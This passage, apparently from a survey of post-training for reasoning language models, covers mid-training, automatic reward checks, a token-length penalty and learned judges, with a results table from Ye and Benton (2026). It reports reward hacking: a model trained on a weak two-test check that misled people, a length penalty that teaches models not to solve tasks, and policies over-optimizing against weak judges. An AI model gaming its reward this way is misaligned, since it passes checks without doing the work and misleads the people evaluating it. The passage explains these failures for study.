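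*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this middle position with controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems models could solve given many attempts when pre-training had left room for improvement and the tasks were hard but not out of reach. The question is now difficult to test on the leading models because developers put reasoning examples into mid-training, a phase between pre-training and post-training. Lambert doubts whether a pre-trained model with almost no reasoning ability still exists. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise included more science, mathematics and code in the mid-training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

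### Gaming an automatic check

A check measures only what its designer thought to test. A final-answer check gives full reward to a lucky guess, and a program can pass every test and still be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the model that misled people was trained with a reward from an automatic check of this kind, limited to the two easiest tests.

Adding another reward to a sound check can also cause trouble. Reflection wanted Beam to solve tasks in few tokens, so it penalized unnecessary ones. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's chief technology officer, told Marshall that a model trained with a naive version of this penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", since writing less is easier than doing the work.

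To see why, suppose a correct solution earns 1, each 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.01, and a serious attempt takes 20,000 tokens. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time earns an average of $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$ by trying and about zero by giving up at once. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time earns an average of 0.4 by trying. The penalty is therefore most dangerous early in training and on the hardest tasks. Antonoglou's remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which, by this account, the model learned to be both correct and brief. The arithmetic suggests that introducing the penalty late, or applying it only to correct solutions, would also help.

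### Where rewards still have to be learned

Nobody can write an answer key for a short story, a piece of advice or a research plan. Lambert still lists preference training as one of the three main post-training methods in 2026, alongside SFT and RLVR. A reward model or a language model acting as judge supplies the scores. Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each field, then train a single model to match the specialists on responses it generates itself. In that last step, the specialists provide the training signal in place of a reward.

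Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how far a weak judge can substitute for scarce expert judgment. Using GRPO, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write stories and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, but required on the order of 100,000 judgments, far more than human experts could supply.

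The researchers then let a model about as capable as the policy do the scoring. The expert's scores rose at first and fell within a few hundred steps, the same over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues saw in summaries. Stopping at the best point gave 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for plans. They tried two ways of improving the weak judge with fresh expert feedback:

| Help for the weak judge | Stories: share of the possible gain | Plans: share of the possible gain |
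|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, or written grading guides, based on the expert's assessments | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgments | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's full written assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics thus helped with stories but not with plans, and rewriting them after the first round helped little. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better, provided it learned from the expert's reasons. Judges that learned only from the expert's scores were easier to exploit. The expert was itself a language model, Claude, so the percentages measure agreement with Claude. Even training on Claude's own scores eventually made the responses much the same.
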